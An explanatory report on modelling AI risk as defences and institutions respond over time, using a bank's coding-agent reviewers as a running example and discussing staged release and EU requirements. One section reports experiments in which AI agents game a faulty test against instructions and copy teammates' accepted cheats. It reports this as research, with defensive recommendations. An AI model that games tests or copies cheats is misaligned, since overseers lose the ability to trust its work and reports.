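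Analysts also need to know which future society is heading for. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* offers country-level indicators of a society's vulnerability to AI risks and its capacity to cope with them and adapt. The prototype covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its developers considered adding loss of control over AI, but thought it was not yet defined well enough for measuring a society's capacity. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to companies and finds the existing definitions of risks from AI agents good enough for that narrower purpose.

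A set of scenarios fails when readers treat the middle scenario as a forecast, or when all the scenarios share a mistake. It also doesn't show how a society gets from one future to another.

### Adding time and a response to the risk model

An analyst can model this feedback by giving the risk model time steps, so that one period's results affect the next. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining these with defender response functions, which are rules that set how defences change after a given amount of attack or harm.

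Suppose the bank's monthly number of changes grows by 500 each quarter, and the share of flaws that reviewers miss is proportional to their workload. At 3,000 changes a month, each reviewer has 50% more to read, so the share they miss rises from 10% to 15%. Suppose also that the bank decides to double its reviewers when more than four flaws a month go live, but takes two quarters to recruit them. The table shows the number of flaws that go live each month under three models.

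| Quarter | Changes a month | Fixed catch rate | Workload matters, bank doesn't respond | Workload matters, bank responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

In the fixed-world model, the number of flaws never reaches the limit of five. In the other two models, it passes the limit in the fourth quarter, even when the bank responds, because the new reviewers arrive too late. A trigger of four total flaws is therefore too high. With a trigger of three, the bank would start recruiting after the second quarter, and the number of flaws would peak at 4.5.

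The bank must recruit earlier under either of the last two models, so it can make that decision without knowing which is right. Participants in the workshop expected the field to need several models for this sort of reason. Jackson and colleagues add that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the protections in the same order, which may be all a decision requires. If the rankings differ too, the analyst can look for the assumption that causes the difference.

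Jackson and colleagues also point to weather forecasting, where forecasters get better-calibrated forecasts by averaging several models and giving more weight to those that have predicted well. This method is harder to use for AI catastrophes because no model has a record of predicting them, so the weights would be guesses. The models can also share a mistake. For example, all three of the bank's models assume that the agents' flaw rate stays at 1%.

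### Safeguards that wear out

The bank's risk model assumes that only workload changes how well its 40 reviewers perform between the first quarter and the fifth. Kroll and colleagues criticise this kind of assumption more generally. Engineers often estimate a safeguard's chance of failure by assuming that it is properly maintained, but risk models seldom include the maintenance. Maintenance involves people's discipline as well as machinery, since staff have to keep following procedures that seem unnecessary. Safety researchers call the gradual decline of both "drift towards failure".

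System dynamics represents this kind of wear with stocks, which are quantities, and the flows that fill or drain them. Suppose the bank's 40 reviewers are all experienced programmers. Eight leave each year, and eight juniors finish three years of training to replace them. Because agents now do the juniors' work, the bank stops hiring juniors after this year's intake. The number of reviewers stays at 40 for three years, while the last juniors finish training, and falls to 32 in the fourth. Even if the bank then immediately resumes hiring eight juniors a year, the number falls to 16 before the first of them are ready. The bank could have seen the problem three years earlier by tracking the number of juniors in training.

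Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a related method of hazard analysis. It treats safety as a matter of control and looks at who can act to prevent harm, and what information they have. Accidents can then happen even when no part has failed. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what, and asks how each control could become unsafe. For code review, someone might:

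- skip the review
- approve a flawed change
- finish the review after the change has gone live
- stop reading partway through

The analyst then looks for conditions that would make each of these likely. At the bank, managers might cut reviewers' jobs because reviewers are reporting fewer flaws, as in the hospital's reinforcing loop. Planting known flaws helps prevent this because it measures the reviewers separately from the agents.

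This analysis needs people who know how the work is actually done. It lists ways that safeguards could decay but doesn't estimate how likely they are. System dynamics adds timing, but its curves depend on how strongly the analyst thinks one thing affects another. Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about future AI disasters and want analysts to study specific, existing systems. That is a reasonable limit for these methods, because a bank can diagram its own controls, but a diagram of an entire society ten years from now would be mostly guesswork.

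### Why a test of one agent can mislead

All the methods so far take their data on agents' behaviour from tests of one agent working alone. Trivedi and colleagues call for tests among participants who adapt, because people and other AI systems react to an agent. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that widespread use can create collective abilities and failures that nobody can predict from a single model. For example, a flaw in a dominant model could appear everywhere the model is used at the same time, or agents trading in the same market could set off a cascade of failures.

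Agent-based simulation requires the fewest resources of any way to study such effects. A computer program represents many individuals who follow simple rules and react to each other. An analyst could have found the phantom-booking problem described earlier by simulating the diners and restaurants. However, a simulation is only as accurate as its rules, and nobody knows the right rules for how a language model will react to its teammates. An adaptive testbed avoids guessing the rules by using the real AI systems.

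*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments of this kind, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. In most experiments with several rounds, that total counts an agent again in each round. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade the agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

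In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
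| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

A company that tested one agent alone would have recorded a 7% cheating rate. But if 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 69% (1 − 0.93¹⁶). If the automatic check accepts that cheat, most of the agents that see it will copy it.

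The first cheats were also easy to provoke. In live teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

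Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels showing which code the check had accepted. One agent in each network was instructed to cheat every time. The cheating rate among the others rose from 11% in the first round after that agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

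Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In one team experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends warning the team before accepting any code, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

These rates can't be applied to ordinary work, where most tasks can be done honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating didn't always spread, either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites experiments by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

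The experiments show that how an agent behaves alone can be a very poor guide to how it behaves in a team. The bank measured its 1% flaw rate on one agent, so it should repeat the test with a team that shares code. The test should use the bank's real instructions and acceptance rules exactly, because one sentence changed Vaid's results so much. Even then, a testbed can't include reviewers who grow careless over a year, or criminals who learn to look for code written by agents.

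### Releasing in stages to measure the response

Only real use can reveal those reactions. Developers often release a system to a few users first and expand if nothing goes wrong. This limits early harm but doesn't measure them well, because the first users are usually volunteers and other things change in the meantime. Developers can turn the same release into an experiment by adding a comparison group.

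Suppose the bank has 40 departments, each with its own reviewer and its own store of code. It chooses 20 at random to get agents now, while the others wait. It plants known flaws in both groups' changes and, before the changes go live, removes any that reviewers miss. After six months, reviewers in the departments with agents catch 82% of planted flaws, down from 90%. In the waiting departments the rate has fallen to 88%, perhaps because of a reorganisation. If the bank looked only at the departments with agents, it would attribute the whole eight-point fall to the agents, although two of those points would have been lost anyway. With 500 planted flaws in each group, the remaining six-point difference has a margin of error of about four and a half points, or somewhat more if departments vary a lot.

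The waiting group has to be people who haven't used the agents, unlike the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy trial. The departments also need separate stores of code, or a bad habit could spread to the waiting group and hide part of the effect. To measure that spread, the bank could let agents see each other's accepted work in ten departments but not in the other ten.

A stopping rule sets out in advance what would end the experiment. With half its departments taking part, the bank expects one dangerous flaw a month to go live. It might withdraw the agents if it discovers four or more in a month. At the expected rate, that would happen by chance in about 2% of months, so the risk of stopping needlessly over six months is about 11%. The bank should accept that risk, because a false alarm would cause a delay, while missing a real problem could cost customers their savings. *Towards Auditing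 AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recommends treating audits of AI systems in use as this sort of statistical problem. It notes that the true outcome may become known late or never, as when a flaw goes live and nobody finds it.

The bank also has to record what people did about each warning, so that a harm they prevented doesn't look like a false alarm. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) proposes recording the model version, its forecast, the rule for acting on it, the action and any human override. If a reviewer rewrites a change that a monitoring tool flagged, and no breach follows, the bank can then see that the warning may have been useful. The record still can't show what would have happened without the rewrite. Xie and colleagues say analysts need deliberate variation, an experiment or explicit assumptions to work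 that out.

A staged release can miss effects that appear only at full scale, just as a trial with 150 walkers would have missed the swaying of the Millennium Bridge. If every bank adopted coding agents, the banks would compete for the same reviewers, and criminals would have more reason to study the agents' mistakes. Six months is also too short to reveal the shortage of trained juniors. The bank can reduce these gaps, but not remove them, by expanding in several steps and making some departments wait longer.

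### Guesses, stories and manipulation

Most of these methods add numbers that nobody has measured, which is a fair criticism, but leaving a response out is also a guess, because it sets the response to zero. The bank's risk model needed only three extra numbers: the effect of workload, the threshold for recruiting and the delay before new reviewers start. The bank can vary each one to see whether it affects the decision. If workload matters half as much as the bank thought, the bank still exceeds its limit, but one quarter later. If new reviewers can start after one quarter instead of two, the bank never exceeds its limit. Researching the delay is therefore more useful than finding the exact effect of workload. The bank can use a rough estimate for any number that doesn't affect the decision, or leave that number out.

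The complaint that models of society are stories nobody can prove wrong is harder to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can't check a model of catastrophes against catastrophes that haven't happened, and suggest testing its parts instead. For example, the bank's model predicts that reviewers will miss 12.5% of planted flaws in the second quarter and 15% in the third. If reviewers still miss 10% after nine months despite the heavier workload, that part of the model is wrong. A scenario that makes no prediction anyone could check in the next year or two should count for much less.

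Analysts could also choose to model whichever response gives the answer they want. A company eager to release an AI system can assume that defenders will adapt quickly, and a campaigner can assume that institutions will fail. Fixed-world analyses can also be manipulated, for instance through the choice of baseline, but modelling a response gives analysts more assumptions to adjust. They can limit this manipulation by fixing their assumptions before they see the test results, and by counting on new defences only if someone has already funded them. Outsiders should be able to run the risk model with their own numbers. Participants in the workshop supported sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies, which would let some outsiders check a risk model without helping attackers.

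One ethical objection to staged release is that it exposes people to harm so that others can learn, and the bank's customers never agreed to take part. If the bank would otherwise give agents to all 40 departments at once, a staged release exposes fewer customers and the bank learns more. But this justifies the experiment only when the harm is limited and the bank can repair it, for example by refunding stolen money. It doesn't justify a staged release of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because one success during the trial could kill many people. The developer of such a model should rely on the other methods and on closed tests, and keep the model private if those leave too much doubt.

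### What the EU requires and who could maintain the models

The most detailed official requirements for modelling AI risk are in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The code is voluntary, so companies can meet their legal duties in other ways, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

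A company that signs the code agrees to model each systemic risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", starting from written scenarios. It must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. The code doesn't define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what it is. The modelling rules don't require companies to account for how defences or institutions respond to the AI, so a company could probably meet them with an analysis that holds the world fixed.

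Other parts of the code come closer to the methods described here:

- **Assumptions:** before release, a company must report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for going ahead would no longer hold. This is close to an assumption register.
- **Updates:** the company must revise its report if one of those conditions comes about, if the way people use the model changes materially, or after a serious incident. For its most capable models it must also do so at least every six months, with some exceptions.
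- **Safety margin:** the margin must allow for safeguards that people get round or switch off.
- **Staged access:** the code lists gradual expansion, guided by monitoring, as one possible protection. It doesn't mention comparison groups.

The first requirement could be very useful to a regulator. If a company's case depends on customers reviewing the model's work, a fall in their catch rate is a foreseeable condition, and the EU's AI Office could ask how the company would detect it. The office seems interested in such evidence. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the office met with signatories in July 2026 and explained how data on the use of a released model can contribute to assessments of systemic risk.

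Someone also has to keep the models current. Developers have the usage data and can afford the work, but they profit from a low risk estimate. Some participants in the workshop wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge them. They also warned that an organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't audit it later. For an overall view, participants discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines the results of many separate models. They noted that governments can press the IPCC to be conservative, and expected AI companies and governments to do the same to a similar body.

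It would be sensible for each developer to keep its own assumption register and for a public body to maintain the shared scenarios and defender response functions. If companies wrote their own, two of them could reach different estimates simply by assuming different police forces. The AI Office is an obvious candidate in Europe, but it may have lacked the staff. When the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter finished, they said nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier and thinking through what they meant. They recommended creating a dedicated foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people.
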